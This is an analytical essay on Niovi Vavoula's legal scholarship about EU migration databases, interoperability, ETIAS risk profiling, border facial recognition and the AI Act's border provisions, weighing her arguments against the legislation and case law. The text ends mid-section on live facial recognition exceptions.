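# Niovi Vavoula on AI in EU migration control and the AI Act's border provisions

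## Vavoula's work on the EU's migration databases

Niovi Vavoula is a legal scholar who studies how the European Union uses databases and algorithms to control migration. She wrote first about the databases in which EU countries record foreigners, then about software that rates travellers by risk, and more recently about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. She earned a law degree in Athens, completed her doctorate at Queen Mary University of London in 2017, and taught migration and security law there from 2018. According to the University of Luxembourg's *Niovi Vavoula joins FDEF as an Associate Professor* (2024), she moved to Luxembourg in February 2024 as associate professor and Chair in Cyber Policy. The university says the country's foreign ministry pays for the chair through its Directorate of Defence. She has written studies for the European Parliament and advised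 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. She has also worked for civil society groups, including the European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE), an alliance of refugee-rights organisations that commissioned her two long papers on the asylum database Eurodac.

### The six databases

In EU law, a third-country national is a person who is not a citizen of any member state. The EU agency eu-LISA manages six EU-wide databases, known as large-scale IT systems, that record such people. The first plans date from the early 1990s, when the Schengen countries were giving up checks at their shared borders. The attacks of 11 September 2001 spurred the creation of a visa database. After 2015, amid terrorist attacks in Europe and large arrivals of refugees, the EU decided to expand from three systems to six. EU citizens appear in them only in limited cases, such as when they sponsor a visa applicant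 or are the subject of a police alert.

| System | Whose data | Contents and main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | People under an alert, mostly third-country nationals | Identity data, biometrics and the reason for the alert, such as an entry ban or arrest request; border checks and policing | Running since 1995 |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Applicants for short-stay visas; revised rules add long-stay visas and residence permits | Application data, photograph, fingerprints; visa decisions, fraud, internal security | Running; legislators agreed the revised rules in December 2020 |
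| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and irregular migrants | Fingerprints; deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Running since 2003; new rules apply from 2026 |
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | All third-country nationals admitted for a short stay | Entries, exits, refusals, fingerprints, facial images; finding people who overstay | Fully running since April 2026 |
| European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) | Travellers who need no visa | Contact details, education, occupation; checks before travel | Not open |
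| ECRIS-TCN | Third-country nationals with convictions | Identity data and biometrics that show which country holds a criminal record | Law adopted in 2019; still in preparation in 2022 |

The date for the EES, 10 April 2026, comes from a travel-trade report, Caribbean News Digital's *La Unión Europea mantiene la incertidumbre sobre la fecha de lanzamiento*, which also describes long queues at airports. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed ETIAS indefinitely. In October Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributed the delay to the EES, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch before the end of the year was unlikely. The EU adopted the ETIAS law in 2018, so a law's date is a poor guide to when its system will start operating, and the same caution applies to the new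 rules for the VIS and Eurodac.

### The book

In *Immigration and privacy in the law of the European Union* (2022), a much enlarged version of her doctoral thesis, Vavoula argues that these databases should be judged by the right to private life. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU bodies and member states when they apply EU law, protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Data-protection law mostly governs how an authority handles the data it holds, while the right to private life first requires a good enough reason to hold them at all. Vavoula draws privacy standards from the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, then assesses each of the six systems against those standards.

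Her own summary of *Immigration and Privacy in the Law of the European Union*, on Queen Mary University of London's page for the book, is blunter. She writes that the systems together track the movements of nearly all non-EU citizens who have had administrative or criminal-law dealings with the EU, and that they systematically violate foreigners' privacy. She explains how this came about through the sociology of risk. A risk is an event that may never happen but that justifies action now, so an authority that thinks in risks always has a reason to collect more data and to sort people earlier. She also uses the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 1791 design for a prison in which a hidden guard can see every inmate at all times. Here she follows Dennis Broeders, who adapted the image to migration and argued that authorities watch foreigners less to discipline them than to keep them out.

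The theory describes a tendency and cannot by itself show that a given database is unlawful. To show that, Vavoula relies on case law. When she wrote, there was no EU-level case law on these systems, so she had to reason from judgments about telephone records and airline passengers. She also sees a benefit in being recorded. In an interview with Security Praxis, she said that states find it harder to ignore registered people or to push them back over the border illegally. In her view, this also gives authorities a motive to stop people before anyone has to register them.

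### Interoperability, tool by tool

For most of their history, the databases were separate, each with its own law and its own list of users. Regulations 2019/817 and 2019/818, adopted in May 2019, connect them, which the EU calls interoperability.

The European Search Portal lets an officer search all the systems they are already allowed to consult with one query and see the combined results on one screen. A shared Biometric Matching Service converts the fingerprints and facial images in five of the systems into templates, so that one search can compare them all. Templates are digital summaries of features selected by an algorithm. The sixth system, ETIAS, has no biometrics. The Common Identity Repository keeps a file on each person registered in any system except the SIS. The file contains the person's names, date of birth, nationality, travel documents and biometrics, and a pointer to the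 database that holds the full record.

The Multiple-Identity Detector compares the identity data in the repository and the SIS and draws coloured links between files. A white link means the records clearly belong to one person, and a green link means two different people have similar data. A yellow link marks an unclear case, and a red link marks identity fraud. The fifth tool, the Common Repository for Reporting and Statistics (CRRS), produces statistics across the systems, such as how many people entered on a visa and later asked for asylum.

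The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, made its case for linking the databases in 2016, months after the Paris attacks and just after those in Brussels. It complained that the databases were "rarely inter-connected" and that this could leave "blind spots notably for law enforcement authorities". Someone could use one name for a visa and another for an asylum claim, and no official would compare the two files. The detector was meant to expose such fraud and spare honest travellers with common names from repeated questioning. The Commission also had to explain why a central store of identities should cover only foreigners. As Evelien Brouwer recounts in *Interoperability and Interstate Trust*, it answered that the design would make EU citizens more secure and so increase public trust.

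### The "deathblow" article

In *Interoperability of EU Information Systems* (European Public Law, 2020), Vavoula asks in the subtitle whether interoperability is a "deathblow" to the privacy of third-country nationals, and she comes close to answering yes.

Vavoula first argues that words like "component" and "repository" disguise the fact that the EU is building new databases, and that the biggest of them, the repository, amounts to mass surveillance. The Court of Justice has distinguished between watching a limited group and watching nearly everyone. In its Opinion 1/15 of 2017, it did not treat the bulk transfer of airline passenger data to Canada as unlawful general surveillance, because the scheme covered only people flying there and served border and security checks. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it rejected laws that made phone companies keep records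 on practically the whole EU population. Vavoula grants that each migration database may be lawful on its own under this distinction, but she argues that the repository is unlawful because it gathers all the groups in one place.

This is the article's boldest claim and probably the easiest to dispute. The people in the repository have applied for a visa or for asylum, crossed a border, stayed without permission or received a conviction. Each of them has therefore had dealings with the authorities, as the air passengers had and the phone users in the other two cases had not. Combining several limited groups does not remove that link. Her point about necessity is harder to answer. The separate systems could already identify the people in them, so the EU needed to give a separate reason for creating a central catalogue. In 2010 the Commission itself called a single overarching system "a gross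 and illegitimate restriction" of privacy, though it was referring to a system built from scratch.

The "deathblow" itself concerns purpose limitation, the rule that an authority may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, or a compatible one. Member states took asylum seekers' fingerprints for Eurodac to allocate asylum claims. The detector would use the same data to look for false identities, which the Eurodac law of the time did not list among its aims. The Commission's usual reply was that interoperability does not change access rights and no authority will see data it could not see before. Vavoula answers that authorities now use their existing access rights for new purposes. She adds that access was never as tightly controlled as the Commission assumed, because each government names its own authorities and the EU only publishes the list. Bulgaria, for example,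 had put its State Agency for National Security on the Eurodac list, although the regulation excluded intelligence services.

The 2024 Eurodac law lists ten purposes, which now gives the new uses a formal legal basis. One can read this as answering Vavoula's objection or as proving it. A rule that legislators can loosen by adding a line to Article 1 offers little lasting protection, and the remaining safeguard is the proportionality test under the Charter.

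Article 20 of the two regulations lets police search the repository with the fingerprints or face of a person they have stopped, in that person's presence, to identify them. The person must in principle be over 12. Police may do this when someone has no credible document, when they doubt the document or the stated identity, or when the person cannot or will not cooperate. A member state must first pass a law that sets out the purposes and procedure. Vavoula calls these random checks. That is not quite accurate for the search, which the article ties to a doubt about identity, but the regulations do not limit how often or on what grounds police may stop people, beyond an instruction to "take into account" the need to avoid discrimination. She expects officers to stop people who look foreign, including EU citizens. The Court of Justice has accepted police identity checks near borders so long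 as they do not amount to border controls, so the danger she describes depends mainly on how each country writes its law.

Her third concern is police access for criminal investigations. Under the older rules, officers who wanted data from the VIS or Eurodac had to show a verifying authority that they were investigating terrorism or another serious crime, that they needed the data in a specific case, and that they had reasonable grounds to expect that the data would substantially help. Interoperability turns this into two steps. Police first check, without prior authorisation, whether any system holds a file on the person. If there is a match (a "hit"), they apply for access under the rules of that system. The Commission said the old procedure was slow and caused investigators to miss information.

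Vavoula replies with usage figures. Between 2015 and 2017 only eight countries searched the VIS for law enforcement, almost 28,000 times in all, and France, Germany and Switzerland made 83 per cent of the searches. In 2018 police in nine countries searched Eurodac 296 times and found 201 matches. Low use could mean that the procedure deterred police or that they had little need of the data. But nobody produced a case in which the procedure had wrongly blocked or delayed an inquiry, and it was up to those who wanted a change to show that it was necessary. Vavoula also predicts that a verifying authority will hardly ever refuse access once it knows a file exists, which is plausible but untested. The first step is also more intrusive than it looks, because an officer who gets a hit in Eurodac already learns that the person has probably sought asylum or entered irregularly.

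### How a wrong record travels

The usefulness of linked databases depends on the accuracy of the data officials enter. Vavoula lists errors such as misspelt names, birth dates invented when the real one is unknown, and faulty transcription into the Latin alphabet. The VIS ran for a time without its quality checks because authorities wanted to register people faster. It keeps records for five years or more, so bad entries remained after the checks resumed.

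Her first ECRE paper, *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact* (2020), describes two court cases in which an error recorded in one country affected a person in another. Spain had apprehended a Cameroonian man for crossing the border irregularly, but Eurodac wrongly listed him as an asylum applicant there. When he applied in France, the French authorities relied on the hit and ordered his transfer to Spain. A court in Nantes quashed the order in 2016, after other papers in the file revealed the mistake. In the second case, Italy had registered an Eritrean girl as an adult. She told the Dutch authorities that she was 15, but they relied on the Italian entry, and the Dutch Council of State upheld their decision in April 2019. It put the burden on her to disprove the recorded date of birth, and found that her baptism document and a copy of her school card were not enough.

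A faulty SIS alert can do similar damage, because member states have to respect one another's alerts and may refuse entry based on them. Vavoula told Security Praxis that even an abusive alert is very hard to challenge, and that linking the systems will amplify existing mistakes, producing false matches and false assumptions. Eurodac also has duplicates. It was built around applications, so one person may have several files. Under the new law, the system links these files in a single sequence, which ends the double counting but also attaches a wrong category to a person's whole history.

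The links could also have the opposite effect. Two files with different birth dates for the same girl might produce a yellow link, and an official would then have to examine the discrepancy that the Dutch authorities were free to disregard. The outcome for her would depend on whether the official saw a clerical error or fraud. The two judgments also predate the links and don't show how often errors occur. The legislators' remedy was to have eu-LISA set up automatic quality controls. Vavoula welcomes these for new data but argues that the EU also needs a procedure for correcting flawed records already stored, especially because few people use their right to have data corrected.

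### Eurodac from 2016 to 2024

Eurodac has changed more than any of the EU's other migration databases. It began as an aid to the Dublin rules, which determine the country responsible for an asylum claim. If Greece fingerprints someone who has crossed its border irregularly and that person applies for asylum in France, the match tells the French authorities that Greece may be responsible. At first, the database did not hold names. The Commission proposed a much larger system in May 2016. Parliament and Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws, reached an unpublished deal on it in 2018, but the deal stalled with the rest of the asylum reform. The Commission added further changes in 2020, and the result became Regulation 2024/1358. Vavoula sets out the new rules in *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* (2024).

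| | Regulation 603/2013 | Regulation 2024/1358 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for biometrics | 14 | 6 |
| Biometrics | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial image |
| Other data | Sex, date and country of registration | Also biographical data, copies of identity documents, security flag |
| People on file | Asylum applicants, irregular border-crossers | Also people staying irregularly, people rescued at sea, people in resettlement or humanitarian admission, and from 2029 people under temporary protection (Ukrainians excepted) |
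| Retention | 10 years for applicants, 18 months for border-crossers | 10 years for applicants, 5 years for irregular migrants, 3 to 5 years for admission procedures, 1 year (renewable) for temporary protection |
| Police access to refugees' data | For 3 years after recognition | Until erasure |

Legislators had reasons for most of this. Fewer than 40 per cent of the irregular migrants whom member states ordered to leave did so, and many countries of origin will not take a person back without a copy of a passport or identity card. Some asylum seekers, Eritreans and Syrians in particular, had refused to give fingerprints, and others had damaged fingertips, so the Commission wanted facial images as well. It defended the lower age as a way to identify children who lose their families or run away from care. *Focus on Eurodac* (2023), Vavoula's second ECRE paper, explains that counting people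 rescued at sea separately would give Mediterranean countries evidence when they ask other member states for help.

Vavoula doubts that the EU showed a need for the change. In the first ECRE paper she notes that the 2020 proposal was the third Eurodac revision in a row without its own impact assessment, and she calls the value of the new data for returns "extremely doubtful". The passport copies have a clear use, and her narrower objection is that two countries could exchange a copy after a hit without storing it centrally. She concedes that combining facial images with fingerprints makes matches more accurate, but she finds no reason to keep all ten prints once there is a facial image too. The Commission's text had raised the possibility of taking fewer prints, but the negotiators dropped it.

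Vavoula's criticism of the retention period is well founded. The five-year period is officially meant to help countries obtain papers for people they want to return, and its defenders pointed to the length of entry bans. But five years is the usual maximum for such a ban, so a person with a two-year ban stays in the database for three years after it ends. Other databases keep data for as long, but that doesn't justify the same period for this one.

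The legislators partly addressed Vavoula's concerns about children. She had complained that the 2016 proposal invoked child protection without making it one of Eurodac's aims, and the 2024 law makes it one. But the rule on compulsion is muddled. Under Article 14, "no form of force" may be used against minors, yet officials may apply "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort where EU or national law permits it. UN agencies and civil society groups had asked in 2018 for a complete exemption for children.

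Vavoula's main data protection concern is the security flag. After border checks, officials must record in Eurodac whether a person could threaten internal security. The adopted text ties this to signs that the person is armed, violent or involved in terrorism or serious crime, which is more definite than the 2020 proposal. Vavoula still finds it unclear whether officials will tick a box or write their own comments, and she regards the field as a breach of the principle that data must be accurate. The entry is a quick judgement that no document can confirm, but it may weigh against an asylum claim years later. It can also rest on weak sources. The 2020 plans had officials consult the SIS, Europol's files and certain Interpol databases, so a government that misused an Interpol notice to pursue an exile could in principle supply the grounds for a flag, and the flag might outlast the notice.

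Vavoula's last objection is to the statistics. Eurodac data, combined with visa and border records through the CRRS, will show which nationalities tend to arrive on a visa and then claim asylum. The figures are anonymous, and the Commission wants them for policy-making. Vavoula fears that consulates will learn of the pattern and refuse visas to later applicants from the same country because of what earlier ones did, leaving them no legal way to reach the EU and ask for protection. In the 2023 paper she also suggests that AI tools could extract such patterns and use them to predict and then block people's movement. She gives no example of this having happened.

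## Her critique of algorithmic profiling and facial recognition, 2017 to 2023

Vavoula worried that officials would use Eurodac statistics on past arrivals to predict what new applicants would do. ETIAS, the planned system for travellers who need no visa, does this openly. The Commission proposed it in November 2016, and the European Parliament's civil liberties committee asked for an outside assessment. In *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, Susie Alegre, Julien Jeandesboz and Vavoula (2017) concluded that nobody had shown a need for the system and that it would interfere significantly with fundamental rights. They also expected it to bring in interoperability by the back door, and ETIAS does work by searching the other databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, questioned the profiling in the same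 year and asked for "convincing evidence" that it was necessary. According to *Fundamental Rights at the Digital Border*, by Timo Zandstra and Evelien Brouwer (2022), the Commission never carried out an impact assessment, although both the committee and the EDPS had recommended one.

The final law kept the profiling, and Vavoula wrote about the system again in two openDemocracy pieces with the legal scholar Elspeth Guild. *The latest personal data grab* criticized how much data the system would collect, and *Travel authorization in the EU* (2020) criticized how it would use that data. Vavoula's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at Schengen Borders* (2021) then extended the critique to automated processing of applications, algorithmic profiling and facial recognition.

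The article's subtitle places all three in "the era of techno-solutionism". Techno-solutionism is the belief that technology can solve long-standing policy problems largely by itself. In a later article, *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Alexandra Karaiskou and Vavoula identify these problems as backlogs and inconsistent decisions. They add that after 2015 the EU came to treat every gap in its information as a gap in its security. The label describes a political habit, and software does sometimes clear a backlog, so the case against ETIAS has to rest on how the system works.

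### One application, step by step

Marina, an invented applicant, is a 24-year-old waitress with a secondary education who lives in São Paulo and wants to spend two weeks in Lisbon. Under the ETIAS law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), she fills in an online form with her identity, passport, address, education and job group. She also answers questions about criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. The system records her IP address and checks that the form is complete and her passport is valid for long enough before she pays the fee.

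The software next makes two kinds of comparison. The first, data matching, searches for Marina in the EU's databases, Europol's data, two Interpol databases and a new ETIAS watchlist. The watchlist names people whom Europol or a member state suspects of terrorism or another serious crime, or expects to commit one. Marina has no record in any of these, so data matching finds nothing unless someone has entered wrong data. The second compares her with the screening rules, which can produce a hit even though she has no record. If neither comparison produces a hit, the system approves her automatically. The legislators expected most applicants to get their authorisation this way, within minutes.

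Suppose, though, that a screening rule singles out young restaurant workers from her city. Her file goes to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, which checks that the hit is correct. This check is useful after a database hit, because the record may belong to someone else with the same name, but after a screening-rule hit it can confirm little more than that Marina is 24, waits tables and lives in São Paulo. The Central Unit then forwards the file to the National Unit of the responsible member state, where an official may ask for more documents or, in exceptional cases, an interview. The legislators wanted fewer than one applicant in a thousand to be interviewed. The official then issues or refuses the authorisation.

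The screening rules may draw on six traits, which Article 33 lists in the chapter *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and occupation. They have to point to a risk of one of three kinds: security, illegal immigration or epidemic disease. The Commission defines these risks further on the basis of several sources:

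- EES statistics on groups that overstay, or that border guards turn away, unusually often
- ETIAS statistics on groups that the National Units refuse unusually often
- correlations between answers on the form and later overstaying or refusal at the border
- evidence from member states about particular threats and groups
- reports on disease from member states and health bodies

The Commission then specifies the risks in a second legal act and reviews them at least every six months. The Central Unit uses these risks to write the indicators, after consulting a Screening Board of National Units and EU agencies. The term "security risk" remains broad, since the regulation defines it as a threat to any member state's public policy, internal security or international relations.

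A similar algorithm will screen applicants for short-stay visas under the revised VIS rules. Karaiskou and Vavoula explain that it leaves out education and adds the purpose of the trip and the countries of destination and first entry. Officials will examine every visa application, whether or not the algorithm returns a hit.

### Traits in place of conduct

Karaiskou and Vavoula object first that a correlation is not a cause. Records may show that people with Marina's traits have overstayed more often than others, but not why, or that the next such person will do the same. A profile can still be useful. If one group does overstay ten times as often as another, officials who look harder at the first will find more overstayers, whatever the cause. The stronger objection is about fairness. Marina comes under suspicion for what strangers did, and she could not have prevented this by behaving differently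 before she applied. To clear herself, she may have to disclose more of her private life than a traveller the rules did not flag.

The second objection is that some traits reveal others. Article 33 bans indicators based on information that reveals race, ethnic or social origin, religion, property, trade union membership or sexual orientation, among other things. Indicators may not rest on sex or age alone, though they may combine either with other traits. Guild and Vavoula call the article contradictory because, in their view, city of residence will often reveal ethnicity, while education and occupation will often indicate property and union membership. They add that sex may indicate sexual orientation. The example of sex is weak, but the example of city of residence is convincing wherever ethnic groups live apart. If Frontex took the ban literally, it could hardly use city of residence.

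Critics have a harder time objecting to the use of nationality. It is not on the article's list of banned grounds, and the EU already uses it to decide who needs a visa and who may use ETIAS instead. A government can argue that a screening rule only refines a distinction that immigration law has always made. But that argument does not cover combinations of traits, because nationality together with age, sex, city and job can describe a social class or a minority quite precisely.

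Guild and Vavoula also warn that algorithms trained on past decisions repeat the biases in them. The regulation creates a feedback loop by making past ETIAS refusals one of the sources for new risk definitions. If National Units refuse many young Brazilians, the refusals become evidence that young Brazilians are a risk, and the resulting rule sends more of their applications to the National Units. Applicants who are refused also cannot show that they would have gone home on time. The overstay figures are better evidence because they record what travellers did, and the six-monthly review lets the Commission drop a rule that fails. Whether it does so will depend on how much weight it gives each source.

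The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red according to the applicant's supposed risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged it in court, arguing among other things that it discriminated by race. In August 2020 the Home Secretary withdrew the tool rather than defend it in court. Karaiskou and Vavoula write that authorities found this tool discriminatory, along with one that New Zealand had used to choose people for deportation and stopped using after evidence that it targeted Indian students. This overstates the UK outcome, because the withdrawal meant that no court ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory. The case does show that a government can run such a system for years and then be unwilling to justify it in public.

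### Facial recognition

The third subject of the 2021 article is facial recognition, which concerns the other databases because ETIAS holds no biometrics. A one-to-one search verifies an identity, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. To find out who a person is, a one-to-many search compares their face with everyone in a database. Vavoula observed that the EU was collecting facial images from a growing number of groups of foreigners and planning for both kinds of search. She concluded that facial recognition was coming, at the borders and inside the member states. Part of this has since happened with the launch of the EES.

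On error rates, Vavoula cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It found that many algorithms wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African American faces more often than pairs of white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100 in one-to-one searches. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate one-to-many systems showed little of it. These figures describe older algorithms. NIST has continued to test newer ones and publishes their error rates by age, sex and region of birth, but travellers today are affected by the error rates of the software that eu-LISA runs. Vavoula also cites research on how differently algorithms perform on children and adults, which matters more now that the new Eurodac law has lowered the age limit.

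### Rare threats and false hits

Each face added to a database creates another chance of a wrong match. Profiling has a related problem when its targets are rare. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 applicants, 100 are real threats. A test that catches 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else produces 99 true hits and 9,999 false ones, so a person with a hit has less than a 1 per cent chance of being a threat. Treating a hit as 99 per cent reliable is the base-rate fallacy. A rule built from age, city and occupation would be far less accurate than this test.

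A smaller share of hits are false when the predicted outcome is more common. If 20,000 of the same million applicants were going to overstay, the same test would give 19,800 true hits and 9,800 false ones. The problem is therefore worst for terrorism and much milder for overstaying, a difference that critics of ETIAS tend to overlook.

The Court of Justice dealt with such errors in *Ligue des droits humains*, its judgment of 21 June 2022 on the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. The directive requires national police units to compare airline booking data with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", profiles meant to reveal suspects unknown to the police. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. States may screen flights into and out of the EU. They may cover all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise choose particular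 routes or airports. They may keep a passenger's data beyond six months only if there is objective evidence of risk.

The judgment cited figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated check were false matches. The Court accepted that such a rate could make the system unsuitable for its purpose, but held that its suitability essentially depended on how well officials checked the results. Christian Thönnes and Vavoula (2023), in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, find this unsatisfying. The Court never stated how many false matches are too many, and it did not address the base-rate fallacy, although the parties had raised it at the hearing. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials can give serious thought to each case when they face thousands of false matches.

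The Court barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review, partly because people cannot effectively challenge a result when nobody can explain how the system reached it. The criteria must also avoid both direct and indirect discrimination, and they must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against.

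The first limit probably does not apply to ETIAS. Guild and Vavoula wrote in 2020 that the screening algorithm would require machine learning, but the regulation contains no such requirement. According to Zandstra and Brouwer, Frontex told researchers in Brussels that the rules were "filtering queries" and involved no AI. eu-LISA has considered using AI to find patterns in the CRRS statistics. Even then, officials could study each pattern and write a fixed rule from it, which the judgment seems to allow. Whether such a system legally counts as AI is a separate question. The requirement to consider favourable circumstances is harder for ETIAS to meet, because Article 33 provides only for indicators that point to a risk. Nothing in Marina's favour can be considered until her application reaches the National Unit.

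### The official behind the decision

The Court required "clear and precise rules" to guide the people who review hits, so that they work uniformly and do not discriminate. Their individual assessment must prevail over the automated result. Thönnes and Vavoula argue that ETIAS fails this test. The regulation requires the Central Unit to verify a hit and the National Unit to "assess" the risk, but gives hardly any guidance on how. The Court left such details to member states for air passengers, but those rules are in a directive, which normally gives states that room. ETIAS rests on a regulation, which applies directly, so Thönnes and Vavoula think the EU's legislators should have settled the purpose and form of human review themselves. They also point out that National Units will judge hits from rules that Frontex wrote and that the units may not understand. A handbook is supposed to help,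 but the regulation leaves its contents largely open.

The judgment was about police use of travel data, and a government could argue that a traveller asking for permission to enter is in a different position. Thönnes and Vavoula answer that security is one of ETIAS's stated aims and that the system is used to look for unknown suspects in the same way. Their answer is persuasive for the security rules but less persuasive for the rules on overstaying.

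Clear rules matter because people do not review a computer's output with an open mind. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated recommendation. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a recommendation when it confirms what one already believes, for instance about a nationality, and to discount it otherwise. Anchoring, a more general effect, keeps a person's judgement close to the first assessment they saw. An official who opens Marina's file already knows that the system has flagged her. Zandstra and Brouwer similarly write that ETIAS brings in a human at the end of the process, after the risk score has influenced how the case is seen.

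The research on these effects is less one-sided than the legal articles suggest. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but a later sample of civil servants did not. Those civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made them more careful. Selective adherence is therefore a real possibility in a National Unit, but it has not been established among trained officials. Janneke Gerards warns in Brouwer, Guild and colleagues' *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (2023), a collection of essays on the judgment, that strict human checks may simply return the prediction to officials who have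 stereotypes of their own.

Thönnes and Vavoula propose fixing ETIAS by strengthening the Central Unit. The unit would get precise criteria for judging risk and guidelines against automation bias and selective adherence, and human-rights experts would have real influence on its reviews. These changes would make decisions more uniform across the member states, but they would also give more power to Frontex, which Thönnes and Vavoula link to systematic human rights violations. They therefore make strong oversight by the EDPS a condition. They do not fully address the problem that the Central Unit, which writes the screening rules, would be judging the results of its own work.

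Defenders of ETIAS can point to Article 26, under which a National Unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of a screening-rule hit. It must assess each applicant individually, and the official must record the justification in the file. Only approvals are fully automatic. The regulation also describes an authorisation as a finding that there are no "factual indications", or reasonable grounds based on them, that the person poses a risk. On a natural reading, shared traits alone therefore cannot justify a refusal. Karaiskou and Vavoula reply that the law does not oblige officials to include facts about the applicant in their assessment, so a superficial review could still satisfy it. The protection is also narrower for database hits. If the SIS holds an entry ban against the applicant, for example, the National Unit must refuse.

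The other safeguard is the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which the regulation created to regularly appraise the system's effect on rights and issue recommendations. Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer provides its secretariat, and according to *The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, setup began in 2021. Thönnes and Vavoula want the board to have a stronger role and better access to information. The most useful information it could request is a count, by nationality, of how often National Units overrule a screening-rule hit.

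## Her case against the AI Act's border rules

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers, usually the developers, have duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most systems carry no special duties. The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

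Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Four of them concern migration, asylum and border control:

- polygraphs and similar tools
- tools that assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter or has entered, including a security, irregular-migration or health risk
- tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence
- tools that detect, recognise or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents

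In *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), a post on the legal website Verfassungsblog, Vavoula argues that this list is partly wrong and incomplete, and that exceptions weaken the duties attached to it. She grants that AI could reduce discrimination by making decisions more consistent. The University of Luxembourg lists her longer article, *The Tr-AI-nsformation of EU Migration, Asylum and Border Management*, as in press at Computer Law & Security Review.

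### Emotion recognition and lie detectors

Vavoula would ban all emotion recognition. The best-known border example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded pilot that Evelien Brouwer describes in *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024). A computer-generated border guard interviewed travellers before their trip, and software used tiny facial movements to score whether they were lying. Brouwer notes that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for a ban on lie detectors.

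Vavoula argues that emotions take their meaning from culture and that facial expressions have no link to inner states. The second claim is stronger than she needs, because a link that was weak and varied between cultures would still be useless for judging a traveller's honesty.

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the ban on the doubtful science, cultural differences in how people express emotion, and the imbalance of power. These reasons support Vavoula's case because they apply at least as well to an asylum seeker in front of a border guard. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to extend the ban to border management and policing, but it dropped the extension in negotiations with the member states.

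Defenders of the final text can point out that listing lie detectors in Annex III does not authorise anyone to use them. The annex covers such tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other law, and recital 63 includes the same limit for polygraphs and emotion detection. A government still needs a legal basis that satisfies the Charter. This answers the charge that the Act legalised lie detectors, but it doesn't explain why the Act has a ban that protects employees but not travellers.

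### Forecasts and face checks

The Parliament also wanted to classify as high-risk any AI that forecasts migration and border crossings, and Vavoula regrets that this failed. She accepts that forecasts help countries prepare reception centres, but fears they also help them stop people on the way, through illegal pushbacks or deals with neighbouring states.

The danger is real, but high-risk status would do little to reduce it. The duties it brings make a system more accurate and better documented, and an accurate forecast is as useful for planning pushbacks as for planning reception centres. The case for classifying forecasts as high-risk is stronger when they use personal data. Brouwer recalls that the EDPS objected to the EU asylum agency's monitoring of social media. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, so this omission is easier to fix than most of the gaps Vavoula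 identifies.

Her complaint about biometric verification, the one-to-one face check, is weaker. The Act leaves it out of the high-risk biometric systems because, according to recital 17, it is likely to have only a minor impact on rights. Vavoula objects that it can discriminate. The NIST figures she cited in 2021 concern false matches, and a false match at a passport gate lets an impostor through. Honest travellers are affected when the gate fails to recognise them, which usually leads to a manual check. Repeated checks on one ethnic group would still be discriminatory, so the exclusion is safest where a border guard is nearby and can quickly correct errors.

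### Live facial recognition

Article 5 bans live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to counter an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to find or identify a criminal suspect. Vavoula fears that authorities will stretch these exceptions to justify mass surveillance of foreigners, because many countries treat breaches of immigration law as crimes, people arriving by sea may be victims of trafficking, and unseaworthy boats put lives in danger.

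The exception for suspects is narrower than she suggests. She quotes it without its last clause, which requires the offence to appear in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A reader supplied the clause in a comment under Brouwer's post. Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, human trafficking, murder and rape, but not irregular entry, irregular stay or migrant smuggling.

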